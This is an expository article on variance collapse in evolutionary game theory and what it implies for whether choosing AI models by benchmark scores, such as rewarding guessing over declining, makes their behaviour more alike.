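# Selection on a single benchmark score and the loss of behavioural variety among AI systems: the variance-collapse model and its limits

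## Background: populations, traits and benchmark scores

Variance collapse is the loss of all differences in a trait across a population. The idea belongs to evolutionary game theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how behaviours spread or die out according to how well they do. In that theory, variance collapse is the usual outcome when selection pushes steadily toward one end of a bounded range. People who build, buy and study AI models often choose among them by a single benchmark score, which looks like the same kind of push. If they all favour the model with the highest score, do models come to behave alike?

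### Benchmarks and leaderboards

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks together with a rule for marking the answers. The simplest score is the share of tasks a model gets right, and a leaderboard ranks many models by their scores. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) gives the Open LLM Leaderboard as an early example, in which every model answered the same questions in the same order. Some leaderboards use votes instead of an answer key. Users type a prompt, read replies from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer.

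Many headline scores are averages over several benchmarks. On 27 October Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, released version 5 of its Intelligence Index, which combines nine benchmarks in four equally weighted groups (knowledge work, coding, science and general). Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol at 55. The best model from any developer other than Anthropic and OpenAI was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, at 50. But Opus 5.5 came top on only three of the nine benchmarks, and five other models led the other six. One of these, Kimi K3.1 Pro, led a coding benchmark despite an overall score of 46.

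Artificial Analysis offers its website, *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*, as a way to "choose the best model and provider for your use case". Researchers also compete on benchmark scores. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) repeats the complaint that evaluation has become "AI as a sport", and argues that reusing the same few datasets encourages people to optimise for them and neglect wider usefulness.

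The marking rule determines which behaviours a high score favours. A model that does not know an answer can guess or decline. According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the tasks in the last version of the Open LLM Leaderboard generally give no credit for "I don't know". On a test like that, guessing never scores lower than declining and sometimes scores higher.

### Five models

Suppose the population consists of five AI models, A to E, each with a fifth of all use. Each model can correctly answer 40% of the questions on some test without guessing. It guesses on some of the remaining questions and declines to answer the rest. A guesses on 10% of those remaining questions, B on 30%, C on 50%, D on 70% and E on 90%. This guessing rate, $z$, is the trait, a measurable feature of behaviour that differs between members of the population.

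The mean of the trait, weighted by each model's share of use, is 0.5. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean:

$$\mathrm{Var}(z) = \frac{0.16 + 0.04 + 0 + 0.04 + 0.16}{5} = 0.08$$

A guessing rate can range from 0 to 1. This range is the strategy space, and 0 and 1 are its boundaries. The variance in guessing rate across a population is at most 0.25, which occurs only when half the members have a rate of 0 and the other half a rate of 1. The variance is zero when all members have the same rate, whatever that rate is.

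("Strategy" implies no scheming here, or even any thought. Karev (2018), in *Evolutionary games*, quotes the biologist John Maynard Smith, for whom the growth form of a plant could count as one. Karev's own strategy space is the same interval from 0 to 1, and the trait is an individual's probability of making one of two moves in a game.)

### How selection moves the mean

If each question now has four options, a blind guess is right one time in four. A model's score is then 0.4 for what it knows plus $0.6 \times 0.25 \times z$ for lucky guesses, or $0.4 + 0.15z$. Model A scores 41.5% and model E scores 53.5%, although both know the same answers.

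The replicator equation turns differences in success into changes in share. In words, a type's share of the population grows in proportion to how far its success exceeds the average. In symbols, with $q_i$ for the share of type $i$, $f_i$ for its success and $\bar f$ for the average success,

$$\frac{dq_i}{dt} = q_i\,(f_i - \bar f).$$

Here $f_i$ is a growth rate and time runs continuously. For arithmetic by hand it is easier to go in rounds and let $f_i$ be a multiplier, the factor by which a model's use grows or shrinks in one round. The new share is then $q_i f_i / \bar f$. Suppose buyers respond to scores so strongly that each extra percentage point adds 0.1 to the multiplier, and that C, in the middle, holds steady:

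| Model | Guessing rate | Score | Multiplier | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 41.5% | 0.4 | 20% | 8% |
| B | 0.3 | 44.5% | 0.7 | 20% | 14% |
| C | 0.5 | 47.5% | 1.0 | 20% | 20% |
| D | 0.7 | 50.5% | 1.3 | 20% | 26% |
| E | 0.9 | 53.5% | 1.6 | 20% | 32% |

The mean guessing rate, weighted by the new shares, is 0.62. It has risen by 0.12, although no model has changed its behaviour.

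The Price equation, which the geneticist George Price published in 1970, gives that figure without the detour through the shares. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives it for any population whose later members trace back to earlier ones. In the notation used above,

$$\bar f\,\Delta \bar z = \mathrm{Cov}(f, z) + \mathrm{E}(f\,\Delta z).$$

The left side is the change in the mean trait, multiplied by average success. The covariance is the selection term, which measures how much success and the trait vary together. It is calculated by multiplying each model's difference from average success by its difference from the average trait, then averaging the products. The expectation $\mathrm{E}(f\,\Delta z)$ is the transmission term. It covers every change between a parent and its descendants, including mutation, the biologists' word for new variation that arises in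 copying. Models A to E stay as they are, so this term is zero for now.

Success in the example rises in a straight line with the trait. Going from never guessing to always guessing would add 1.5 to the multiplier (0.15 in score, times ten). Call this slope $s$, the strength of selection. Each model's distance from average success is then exactly $s$ times its distance from the average trait, so the covariance is $s$ times the average squared distance, and the average squared distance is the variance:

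$$\bar f\,\Delta \bar z = s\,\mathrm{Var}(z) = 1.5 \times 0.08 = 0.12$$

The average multiplier in the first round is 1, so the mean moves by 0.12, consistent with the table. Frank notes that the same formula holds when success does not follow a straight line, with $s$ as the slope of the best-fitting line.

In continuous time the relation simplifies to $d\bar z/dt = s\,\mathrm{Var}(z)$, so the mean changes at a rate equal to the variance times the strength of selection, $s$. Karev proves this for two-player games, where $s$ changes over time, depending on the payoffs and on how common each move currently is.

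Selection therefore depends on variance, and it also tends to reduce it. After one round, the variance among the five models has dropped from 0.08 to about 0.066, and if the multipliers stay the same, the mean moves by only 0.083 in the next round. Part of that slowdown comes from the average multiplier, which has risen to 1.18. The Price equation alone is not enough to calculate the mean all the way to the boundary, because the next mean depends on the current variance, the next variance depends on a further statistic about the lopsidedness of the distribution, and so on without end. Karev avoids this problem by tracking the whole distribution.

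Critics of the Price equation, including Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield, have dismissed it as a tautology. Frank, who believes his own earlier work was the first to call it one, agrees but does not see this as a flaw, because the equation is an exact rewriting of total change that separates selection from everything else. No measurement of AI models could therefore refute the equation, but measurements can help determine what goes into it, such as whether a trait is associated with success and how much developers change their models between releases.

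### One end, the middle, or both ends

The five models so far undergo directional selection, in which more of a trait (or less of it) always brings more success. The marking rule sets the direction. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of factual knowledge that subtracts a point for a wrong answer and leaves the score unchanged when a model declines to answer. A blind guess among four options loses half a point on average. Under that rule, model A would score 37 and model E only 13, and selection would drive the guessing rate toward 0 instead of 1. In the current Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis gives 10% of the total weight to accuracy on this test, which favours guessing, and another 5% to avoiding false answers, which discourages it.

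Selection can also favour a middle value, which biologists call stabilising selection. Buyers might dislike both false answers and models that often decline to answer. *KGHaluBench* (2026) reports that GPT-oss-20B declined 55.93% of the questions in a test of factual knowledge and Claude Sonnet 4 declined 49.40%, and warns that too much declining severely limits a model's usefulness. If the five models have multipliers of 0.6, 1.1, 1.6, 1.1 and 0.6, the mean stays at 0.5 and the variance falls from 0.08 to 0.056.

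The opposite case, disruptive selection, favours both extremes. This could happen if half the buyers want a system that answers every question and the other half want one that never gives a false answer. With multipliers of 1.4, 0.9, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.4, the mean again stays at 0.5, but the variance rises to 0.104.

In both cases the covariance between success and the trait is zero, so the Price equation shows no change in the mean even though the population changes a good deal. Frank points out that $z$ can stand for any measurement, including squared distance from the mean, in which case the same equation tracks the spread. A constant mean is therefore no evidence that variety is constant. Nor does a fall in variance by itself show which kind of selection caused it.

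### Scores, behaviour and outputs

Three different things go by names like "variety" or "diversity" among AI models, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

One is the variance of scores. A benchmark is called saturated when the best models all score close to the maximum, so that it no longer separates them. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped a science test, GPQA Diamond, from its index in September for this reason. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) studied saturation across 60 benchmarks, using measures such as the scores of the top five models. Bunched scores reflect the test as much as the models, and models with the same score can behave quite differently. In the results of Jackson and colleagues, Grok 4 and GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, 39%. Grok 4 gave a wrong answer to 64% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, and GPT-5 to 81%, which is about two fifths of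 the whole test for Grok 4 and about half for GPT-5. *KGHaluBench* shows a starker contrast between two small models. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both scored 38.80%, but their false-answer rates were 30.00% and 58.67%.

That gap between Llama and Gemma is variance in behaviour between models. Both the collapse result and the question about AI models concern this variance.

A single model can also respond differently when someone runs it again or rewords the prompt. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 easy prompts in groups of four related versions. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on single tries, but their average dropped to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and related versions. A trait such as the guessing rate is therefore always an average over many questions or runs.

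The five models make it possible to put numbers on the difference. Pick a model at random according to its share at the start, give it a question it does not know, and record 1 if it guesses and 0 if it declines. The variance of that record splits exactly into a part between models and a part within them:

$$\bar z(1-\bar z) = \mathrm{Var}(z) + \mathrm{E}[z(1-z)], \qquad 0.25 = 0.08 + 0.17$$

Most of the variety a user would meet in this population is within the individual models. In a population of five copies of model C, each guessing half the time, users would still see plenty of guessing and plenty of declining, and the total variance would still be 0.25, but the variance between models would be zero. If half the models always guessed and half never did, the total would again be 0.25, but all of it would lie between models. The pooled answers alone are not enough to distinguish these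 populations, but selection on whole models would affect them differently because it acts on the variance between models, which is zero among the five copies and as large as possible in the divided population.

### Rivals and successors

The models in the example compete at one time. Much of what people mean by AI progress is something else, the replacement of a developer's model by its next one. An earlier line-up in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* had Claude Opus 5 in front, with GPT-5.6 Sol among the models just behind. Those two were rivals. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 are successive models of one developer. (Successive models need not form a lineage, a line of models connected by copying, such as a base model and the versions that developers make from it by further training. A developer can start afresh.)

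In the Price equation, competition between rivals belongs to the selection term, while replacement belongs to the transmission term if the new model is treated as the old one's descendant. Suppose that during the round in the table, the developer of C replaces it with a model that guesses at a rate of 0.8. C makes up a fifth of the population, so this increase of 0.3 in its rate adds 0.06 to the mean, which ends at 0.68 instead of 0.62. The extra change occurs because one company changed its product, with no further shift among buyers. The company may have been watching the same leaderboard, or it may have had an unrelated reason.

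Homogenisation is a fall over time in how much behaviour varies across AI models, so showing it requires an earlier measurement to compare with today's. If each of one developer's releases guesses more than the last, that trend alone does not make different developers' models more alike. They grow more alike only if other developers' releases come to guess about as much, or if buyers settle on models that do.

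## Why variance falls to zero at a boundary

Karev's solution for the whole distribution can show where the five models would end up, which the Price equation alone could not. In Karev's model, players meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or defects. The trait, $\alpha$, is a player's probability of defecting, and the player's offspring inherit the same $\alpha$.

### Solving for the whole distribution

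Payoffs in this model are growth rates. Write $G_{ij}$ for the payoff to a player who makes move $i$ against move $j$, with 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Let $x$ be the fraction of all moves that are defections, which equals the mean of $\alpha$. If $l(t,\alpha)$ is the number of players (strictly, the density) with probability $\alpha$ at time $t$, then

$$\frac{dl}{dt} = l\,\big[(1-\alpha)\big(G_{00}(1-x)+G_{01}x\big) + \alpha\big(G_{10}(1-x)+G_{11}x\big)\big].$$

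The first term is what a player earns by cooperating, weighted by how often it cooperates, and the second is the same for defecting. Collecting everything that multiplies $\alpha$ turns this into

$$\frac{dl}{dt} = l\,[\alpha s + c], \qquad s = (G_{10}-G_{00})(1-x) + (G_{11}-G_{01})\,x,$$

where $c$ is the same for all players at any given moment. The quantity $s$ is the extra payoff from defecting instead of cooperating, averaged over the opponents a player currently meets. It is the strength of selection from the previous section.

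Now add up $s$ over time and call the running total $w$, the accumulated selection. A type's numbers grow by a factor of $e^{\alpha w}$, times another factor that comes from $c$ and is the same for every type. Dividing by the size of the whole population gets rid of the shared factor:

$$P(t,\alpha) = \frac{P(0,\alpha)\,e^{\alpha w}}{M(w)}, \qquad M(w) = \int_0^1 e^{\alpha w}P(0,\alpha)\,d\alpha.$$

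$P(0,\alpha)$ is the starting distribution of the trait and $P(t,\alpha)$ is the distribution at time $t$. $M$ is the moment generating function of the starting distribution, and here it only makes the shares add up to one. The factor $e^{\alpha w}$ changes the relative numbers of the types. At $w=10$, each extra 0.1 of $\alpha$ has multiplied a type's relative numbers by $e$, about 2.7, and the ratio of players who always defect to players who never do has grown by a factor of about 22,000.

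Time and payoffs enter only through $w$. Two populations with the same starting distribution and the same accumulated selection end up with the same distribution, even if one took a week and the other a century. The algebra is not specific to biology. Smerlak and Youssef (2016), in *Universal Statistics of Selected Values*, argue for studying selection as a mathematical transformation, whether the process is natural or artificial.

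$M$ turns out to be more than a bookkeeping device. Differentiating it once brings down a factor of $\alpha$ inside the integral, and differentiating twice brings down $\alpha^2$. So $M'/M$ is the current mean of $\alpha$ and $M''/M$ is the current mean of $\alpha^2$, which gives

$$\frac{d\log M}{dw} = \mathrm{E}[\alpha] = x, \qquad \frac{d^2\log M}{dw^2} = \frac{M''}{M}-\left(\frac{M'}{M}\right)^2 = \mathrm{Var}(\alpha).$$

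Together with $dw/dt = s$, these give the rule $dx/dt = s\,\mathrm{Var}(\alpha)$ again, now with a formula for the variance. This leaves a single differential equation for $w$.

A number between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its square, so the mean of $\alpha^2$ is at most $x$, the mean of $\alpha$, and the variance is at most $x - x^2 = x(1-x)$. The variance can be anywhere from 0 to 0.25 when the mean is 0.5, but it must be zero when the mean is 1. If $w$ grows without limit, each value of $\alpha$ below the top becomes rarer relative to the values above it, so the mean goes to 1 and the variance goes to zero.

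### A Prisoner's Dilemma

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In one of Karev's numerical examples, a player gets 1 for mutual cooperation, −1 for cooperating with a defector, 2 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for mutual defection. A player therefore gains exactly 1 by defecting in either case (2 instead of 1, or 0 instead of −1), so $s$ is always 1 and $w$ is the time elapsed.

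Suppose every value of $\alpha$ is equally common at the start. Then $M(w) = (e^w-1)/w$, and taking derivatives of its logarithm gives

$$x = \frac{1}{1-e^{-w}} - \frac{1}{w}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\alpha) = \frac{1}{w^2} - \frac{e^w}{(e^w-1)^2}.$$

| Accumulated selection $w$ | Mean | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.0833 (1/12) | 0.289 |
| 1 | 0.582 | 0.0793 | 0.282 |
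| 5 | 0.807 | 0.0332 | 0.182 |
| 10 | 0.900 | 0.0100 | 0.100 |
| 20 | 0.950 | 0.0025 | 0.050 |

The variance falls slowly at first, by only 5% between $w=0$ and $w=1$, while the mean moves by 0.08. At large $w$, the second term in the formula is negligible and the variance is approximately $1/w^2$, so each doubling of $w$ cuts the variance to a quarter.

The $1/w^2$ rate comes from the shape of the distribution near the boundary. A player's distance from always defecting is $d = 1-\alpha$. Relative to the number of players at the boundary, selection has multiplied the number at distance $d$ by $e^{-wd}$. If the starting distribution is flat and $w$ is large enough that the cut-off at $d=1$ hardly matters, the distances are then exponentially distributed with mean $1/w$ and variance $1/w^2$. The standard deviation is therefore about as large as the mean distance from the boundary, as the last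 two rows of the table show. At $w=20$, the mean of $\alpha$ is rising at only 0.0025 per unit of time.

The variance can also fall to zero in this way when the starting distribution is not flat. Smerlak and Youssef's *Limiting fitness distributions in evolutionary dynamics* (2015) proves a more general result about the distribution of growth rates in a population with no new variation. Suppose there is a highest growth rate and, close to it, the starting density is roughly proportional to the distance from it raised to some power $k \ge 0$. The variance then eventually falls as $1/t^2$, and the shape of the distribution approaches a reversed gamma distribution, which for $k=0$ is the reversed exponential just described. The result applies to the Prisoner's Dilemma above because growth rates there differ between players only through $\alpha$. The starting distribution affects the constant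 factor in the variance. If players become steadily rarer toward $\alpha=1$, so that $k=1$, the variance approaches $2/w^2$, which at $w=20$ is 0.005 instead of 0.0025.

Smerlak and Youssef also simulated a finite population of 100,000 individuals, with reproductive success spread evenly over the lower half of the permitted range. The distribution first moved toward the reversed exponential. New mutations, which the theorem leaves out, dominated only later.

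The five models of the previous section do not fit the theorem's assumption, because there is nothing between D at 0.7 and E at 0.9. Applying the factor $e^{\alpha w}$ to five equal shares gives a variance of 0.0072 at $w=10$, 0.00076 at $w=20$ and about 0.000013 at $w=40$. That is an exponential fall, far quicker in the end than $1/w^2$. With a continuous range there is always some other type just short of the best one, and it takes a lot of selection to separate the two. With five models, the runner-up is a fixed distance behind. The five also collapse at 0.9, not at 1, since selection without new variation cannot go beyond the most extreme type already present. (Karev avoids the issue by assuming that players with $\alpha=0$ and $\alpha=1$ exist at the start.)

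The variance does not reach zero at any finite time in either case. The factor $e^{\alpha w}$ is positive for every $\alpha$, so every type that exists at the start keeps some share. At $w=20$, from the flat start, about one in 22,000 players still defects less than half the time. Such small shares persist because the model treats the population as infinitely divisible. A population of a thousand would probably have no such players left, and selection does not bring back a type that has died out.

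The collapse also happens without the convenient payoffs that made $s$ constant. In any Prisoner's Dilemma, $s$ is a weighted average of two positive numbers, the gain from defecting against a cooperator and the gain from defecting against a defector. It never drops below the smaller of the two, so $w$ grows without limit and the population ends up at $\alpha=1$.

### Variance can rise before it falls

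A population with a flat starting distribution is already nearly as varied as one with a single broad hump can be. Karev's own illustration of the same game starts instead from a population in which hardly anybody defects. The density is proportional to $e^{-10\alpha}$, cut off at 0 and 1, so the mean is 0.1 and most players are close to the lower boundary.

Selection multiplies this by $e^{\alpha w}$, which makes it $e^{(w-10)\alpha}$. At $w=10$ the two exponents cancel and the distribution is exactly flat. The variance on the way there and beyond is:

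| $w$ | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 0.193 | 0.033 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.083 |
| 15 | 0.807 | 0.033 |
| 20 | 0.900 | 0.010 |
| 30 | 0.950 | 0.0025 |

The variance grows more than eightfold before it starts to fall, although the direction and strength of selection stay constant. It does not return to its initial value until $w=20$.

What determines whether variance rises or falls at a given moment? Karev (2023), in *On the scope of applicability of the models of Darwinian dynamics*, derives the answer from the Price equation. It is the third central moment, the average cubed distance from the mean:

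$$\frac{d\,\mathrm{Var}(\alpha)}{dw} = \mathrm{E}\big[(\alpha-x)^3\big].$$

Cubing keeps the sign of each distance and gives large distances much more weight. When most players are bunched near 0 and a thin tail stretches toward 1, the tail dominates and the third moment is positive. Selection then increases the share of players in the tail, and the population spreads out. Past the halfway point, the thin tail lies on the other side, among players that selection is removing, and the spread shrinks. Multiplying the right side by $s$ gives the rate of change per unit of time. Karev's final formula omits that factor, which is harmless when selection favours higher values but gives the wrong sign when it favours lower ones. If selection pushes the population above toward never defecting, its variance falls from the start.

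The variance of the five models fell from 0.08 to about 0.066 in one round, although this rule gives no initial change when guessing rates start out symmetrical, as theirs did. When selection happens in rounds, the mean jumps, and the variance also falls by the square of that jump. Here that is $0.12^2 = 0.0144$, which accounts for the whole fall. Selection in large, infrequent steps therefore narrows a population somewhat faster than the continuous equations suggest.

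Breeding simulations also show the early rise in variance. *Influence of epistasis on response to genomic selection using complete sequence data* (2017) reports that genetic variance increased in the first generations of selection for higher values of a trait, because the gene variants with large favourable effects were initially rare, and that it later fell markedly. Selection for lower values from the same starting point reduced the variance quickly. In *Optimizing progeny allocation strategies in breeding schemes while updating genomic prediction models* (2026), variance tended to rise for two generations, which the paper attributes to the same cause. A gene variant contributes the most variance when half the population carries it, so a rare variant increases variance as it spreads toward one half and reduces it afterwards. The paper adds that simulations starting from a cross between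 two parents generally show no such rise, because the frequencies begin near one half.

So a population whose variety is growing may still be in an early stage of steady selection in one direction. A new behaviour that brings success but that only a few members have will make the population more varied before it makes it uniform. A variance of 0.033 appears twice in the last table, once as variance rises and once as it falls, so the figure alone does not show whether variety is growing or shrinking.

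The mean helps to separate the two. Karev proves that, of all distributions with the current mean, selection always produces the one closest to the starting distribution, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The starting distribution and the current mean therefore determine the current variance. From a flat start, a population with a mean of 0.9 must have a variance of 0.010, whichever game it has been playing. The bound $x(1-x)$ alone would allow any variance up to 0.09. A measured variance of 0.05 at that mean would imply that the starting distribution was not flat, or that something besides this kind of selection was at work.

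### The Stag Hunt: which end wins

In a Stag Hunt, each player does best by matching the other's move. If matching always scores one point more than not matching, defecting scores one point more than cooperating against a defector and one point less against a cooperator. The average advantage of defecting is therefore $s = x-(1-x) = 2x-1$, where $x$ is the share of moves that are defections. Selection favours defection if more than half of all moves are defections, and cooperation if fewer are.

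Karev starts this game from two populations with almost flat distributions, one with a mean of 0.4992 and the other with a mean of 0.5008. The first collapses at 0 and the second at 1. A difference of 0.0016 in the starting mean, too small to see in a graph of the two distributions, determines whether a population ends up as all cooperators or all defectors. Karev remarks that the outcome may look random because it depends on small accidents in the population's initial make-up.

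A population whose mean starts at exactly 0.5 does not change, whatever its distribution, because $s$ is zero and no selection accumulates. This equilibrium is unstable, so any disturbance of the mean starts a collapse toward one end or the other.

The start is also very slow. With the mean at 0.5008, $s$ is only 0.0017, and the equations give about 28 units of time before $w$ reaches 1. The variance drops by less than 5% in that time, whereas the Prisoner's Dilemma, from a flat start, would have reduced it from 0.083 to 0.0013. The Stag Hunt then speeds up, and the variance falls to 0.010 by about time 45. Someone who watched only the first half of the population's history would have seen almost no loss of variety and could not have predicted the later drop from it.

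None of this can happen if success depends only on a fixed answer key. A model's score on such a test is the same whatever other models do, so if use simply follows the score, $s$ keeps its sign and the starting mean has no say in the direction. Destinations become uncertain only when the value of a behaviour depends on how many others share it. (It can also depend on that in the opposite way. In the Hawk-Dove game the rarer move does better, and the population keeps its variety.)

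### Curved payoffs

In both games, a player's payoff is a straight line in its own $\alpha$. Karev (2020), in *Dynamics of Strategy Distribution in a One-Dimensional Continuous Trait Space*, adds a squared term, so that a player with trait $u$ who meets one with trait $v$ earns

$$-au^2 + buv + cu.$$

With a positive $a$, more of the trait helps up to some point and then hurts. If the trait starts out with a normal distribution of variance $\sigma^2$, it stays normal, and its variance at time $t$ is

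$$\frac{\sigma^2}{1+2a\sigma^2 t}.$$

This variance also goes to zero. If $2a > b$, the mean settles at $c/(2a-b)$, which need not be near a boundary. In Karev's example ($a=2$, $b=c=1$, starting variance 1), the whole population ends up at one third. So variance collapse does not require a boundary, and bunching at one end is not its only sign.

Variance falls more slowly when the best value is in the middle, though. In this example it is 0.024 at time 10 and 0.012 at time 20, so doubling the time halves the variance instead of quartering it. Cebra and Strang (2024) prove the same $1/t$ rate for populations that vary in several traits at once, in *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors*. The fall is slower because payoffs are flat at the top of a hump, so two types close to the best value earn almost the same and selection changes their relative shares very little.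 At a boundary the payoff is still sloping, so even small differences in the trait keep producing differences in growth.

When $a$ is negative, selection rewards extremes, and a bounded range can then increase variance. Karev starts one such population bunched around the middle of a range from −1 to 1, with a variance of about 0.05, and it splits toward the two ends ($a=-10$, $b=-6$, $c=1$). The split stops when the payoffs at the two ends are equal, which works out to seven twelfths of the population at 1 and five twelfths at −1, with a variance of 0.97. Both ends survive because the negative $b$ lowers the payoff of whichever end becomes too common. Without that term, the end with the slightly higher payoff would eventually hold the whole population.

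A population can also collapse in one respect and stay varied in another. In *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (Karev, 2024), players differ both in whether they cooperate and in the size of the group they interact in, which changes the payoffs. In one example, the payoffs before adjusting for group size are 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for lone cooperation, 3 for lone defection and 1 for mutual defection. Defection takes over, and so do the largest groups. In another example, the corresponding payoffs are 9, −1, 10 and 0. Defection takes over again, but every group size survives. Both examples are Prisoner's Dilemmas at every group size, but they differ in the payoff once everybody defects. That payoff is still higher in larger groups in the first example, whereas in the second it is zero in groups of every size, so selection on group size stops while the population still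 contains a mixture of sizes.

### Models that hold the variance constant

Some models hold the variance constant. In their well-known 2005 textbook, Vincent and Brown set the mean trait's rate of change equal to the variance times the slope of success, much as above, but argue that the variance stays constant when the distribution is symmetrical and narrow. Several later models simply set it to a fixed number. Karev (2023) traces Vincent and Brown's argument to a calculus error. A type's share is its number divided by the total, and the textbook treats the derivative of that ratio as the ratio of the two derivatives. The correct derivative leads back to the replicator equation, in which the variance changes at a rate that depends on the third moment.

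Karev shows that with linear payoffs, the variance stays constant only if the starting distribution is normal. Symmetry alone is not enough, because selection can skew a symmetrical distribution immediately. A normal distribution requires a trait with no upper or lower limit. On any bounded range, steady selection of this kind takes the variance to zero.

Karev also solves an example in which the growth rate is not linear in the trait. The trait ranges from 1 to 2, all values are equally common at first, and a type with trait $v$ grows at a rate of $1 - v^2N$, where $N$ is the population size. Types with higher values always grow more slowly, and in the exact solution the distribution collapses to 1. If the variance is held fixed instead, the equation for the mean has no equilibrium at 1, so the mean keeps falling toward 0, even though no member of the population can have a value below 1.

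The same thing happens in the Prisoner's Dilemma with a flat start. If the variance stayed at 1/12, the mean probability of defecting would rise by 1/12 per unit of time, reach 1 at time 6 and then exceed it, which is impossible. The true mean at time 6 is 0.836. Assuming constant variance causes little error over short periods, and at time 1 it gives a mean of 0.583 when the correct figure is 0.582.

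## When selection in one direction leaves variance in place

The collapse at a boundary depends on four assumptions: the trait has a highest possible value, more of it always brings more success, offspring copy their parents exactly, and conditions stay the same. Dropping one assumption sometimes preserves the variance. In other cases it only changes where the population ends up or how long the collapse takes.

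### A trait with no upper limit

A guessing rate cannot exceed 1, but nothing comparable limits the length of a model's answers. For a trait $x$ without limits, suppose success is $gx - \tfrac12 kx^2$. Here $g$ is how steeply success rises at $x=0$, and $k$ is how fast the returns diminish. If the trait starts with a normal distribution, Cebra and Strang show that it keeps one. For a single trait, their equations for the mean and the variance $V$ come down to

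$$\frac{d\bar x}{dt} = V\,(g - k\bar x), \qquad \frac{dV}{dt} = m - kV^2,$$

where $m$ is the variance that mutation adds per unit of time. Leave mutation out for the moment, so that $m=0$.

If returns do not diminish ($k=0$), the mean rises at the constant rate $gV$ and the variance does not change, as the previous section noted for normal distributions. Multiplying a normal density by $e^{wx}$ only shifts it upward by $wV$. The variance stays constant because a normal distribution has no upper limit, so however far the population has moved, some members are still ahead of the rest and selection can multiply them.

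A real population is finite, though, so it has a highest-scoring member. Among a thousand draws from a normal distribution, the highest is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. Once selection has moved the mean that far, few members, if any, score above it, and the population collapses onto its best existing type much as it would at an upper limit on the score. The lack of a limit therefore preserves variance in the long run only if better members keep being added.

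If returns diminish ($k>0$), the variance falls as $1/t$ and the population settles at $g/k$, as with the hump-shaped payoffs in the previous section. If returns accelerate ($k<0$), so that each extra unit of the trait brings more than the one before, the variance grows. In Cebra and Strang's equations it becomes infinite at a finite time, $1/(|k|V_0)$, where $V_0$ is the starting variance. The variance of an actual population can't become infinite, but accelerating returns do increase it, even while the mean is rising.

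### Keeping only the top scorers

So far, a small difference in success has meant a small difference in growth. Truncation selection is a harsher rule that eliminates every candidate below a cut-off and treats the rest equally, as when someone tests fifty candidates and keeps the best five.

Suppose the trait is normally distributed and the score measures it exactly. Let $z$ be the cut-off and $i$ the mean of the survivors, both in standard deviations above the mean before selection. Selection then leaves a fraction $1 - i(i-z)$ of the original variance.

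| Share kept | Cut-off $z$ | Rise in mean $i$ | Variance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 0 | 0.80 | 36% |
| Top fifth | 0.84 | 1.40 | 22% |
| Top tenth | 1.28 | 1.75 | 17% |
| Top thousandth | 3.09 | 3.37 | 7% |

Smooth selection on the same trait could raise the mean by 0.80 standard deviations without reducing the variance. A cut-off reduces the variance because it removes the whole lower part of the distribution and adds nothing to the upper tail.

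The first cut causes most of the loss. A second halving keeps the top quarter of the original population and leaves 24% of its variance, and a third leaves 18%. With exact copying, further cuts take the variance toward zero, but each removes less than the one before.

Scores rarely measure a trait exactly. If the score and the trait are jointly normal with correlation $r$, the fraction of the trait's variance that the cut removes is $r^2$ times the fraction it removes from the score's variance. Keeping the top tenth by a score that correlates at 0.5 with some behaviour leaves 79% of the variance in that behaviour, compared with 17% of the variance in the score. A behaviour unrelated to the score loses variance only by chance, although that loss can be large with five survivors.

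Cebra and Strang compared selection rules in simulations. In each generation, they replaced all the competitors with children, who inherited their parent's traits with a small random change. Letting only the top 10% reproduce concentrated the population faster than two gentler rules, under which the chance of reproducing rose smoothly with performance. They also varied other settings, including the number of competitors and the number of opponents each one met, but only making the random changes large prevented concentration.

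### New variation

With mutation in the equations, diminishing returns no longer take the variance to zero. It stops changing when mutation adds exactly as much as selection removes, so that $m = kV^2$ and

$$V^* = \sqrt{m/k}.$$

If $k=4$, as in the hump-shaped example of the previous section, and mutation adds 0.01 to the variance per unit of time, the variance settles at 0.05. Because of the square root, doubling this variance takes four times as much mutation. A population can reach 0.05 from above or below. One that starts below it becomes more varied, even though selection is just as strong.

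Such a balance is also possible at a boundary. In the Prisoner's Dilemma of the previous section, defecting always gained one point. Suppose now that mutation consists of many small steps in both directions, none of which can go past 1, and that away from the boundary it adds 0.0001 to the variance per unit of time. Solving the replicator equation with this extra term gives a steady state with a mean of about 0.96 and a variance of about 0.0009. The population is narrow, with a standard deviation of 0.03, but its variance no longer falls to zero. Eight times as much mutation would quadruple the variance.

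Mutation can keep increasing the variance of a population's traits when there is neither a boundary nor any penalty for extremes. *Mutation—selection balance on an infinite trait space* (Pollett, 2026) models a population whose traits can be any whole number, positive or negative. All individuals reproduce at the same rate, which falls as the population approaches a fixed ceiling. Mutation shifts the traits of some offspring, and the trait determines the death rate. If death rates stay below some maximum however extreme the trait, the population may never settle into a stable distribution of traits. In the simplest case, where the trait doesn't affect survival and the birth rate exceeds the death rate, population size settles while the variance of the traits grows in proportion to time. In a simulation where higher traits brought lower death rates, population size again settled and the mean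 trait kept rising.

Pollett proves that if death rates instead increase without limit toward both extremes, and the birth rate is high enough, the population has exactly one non-zero equilibrium, in which every trait keeps a positive share. The proof does not establish that the population returns to this equilibrium after a disturbance, though numerical calculations suggest that it does. Holding the traits in place requires selection that gets harsher the further out a trait lies, not just a cap on total numbers.

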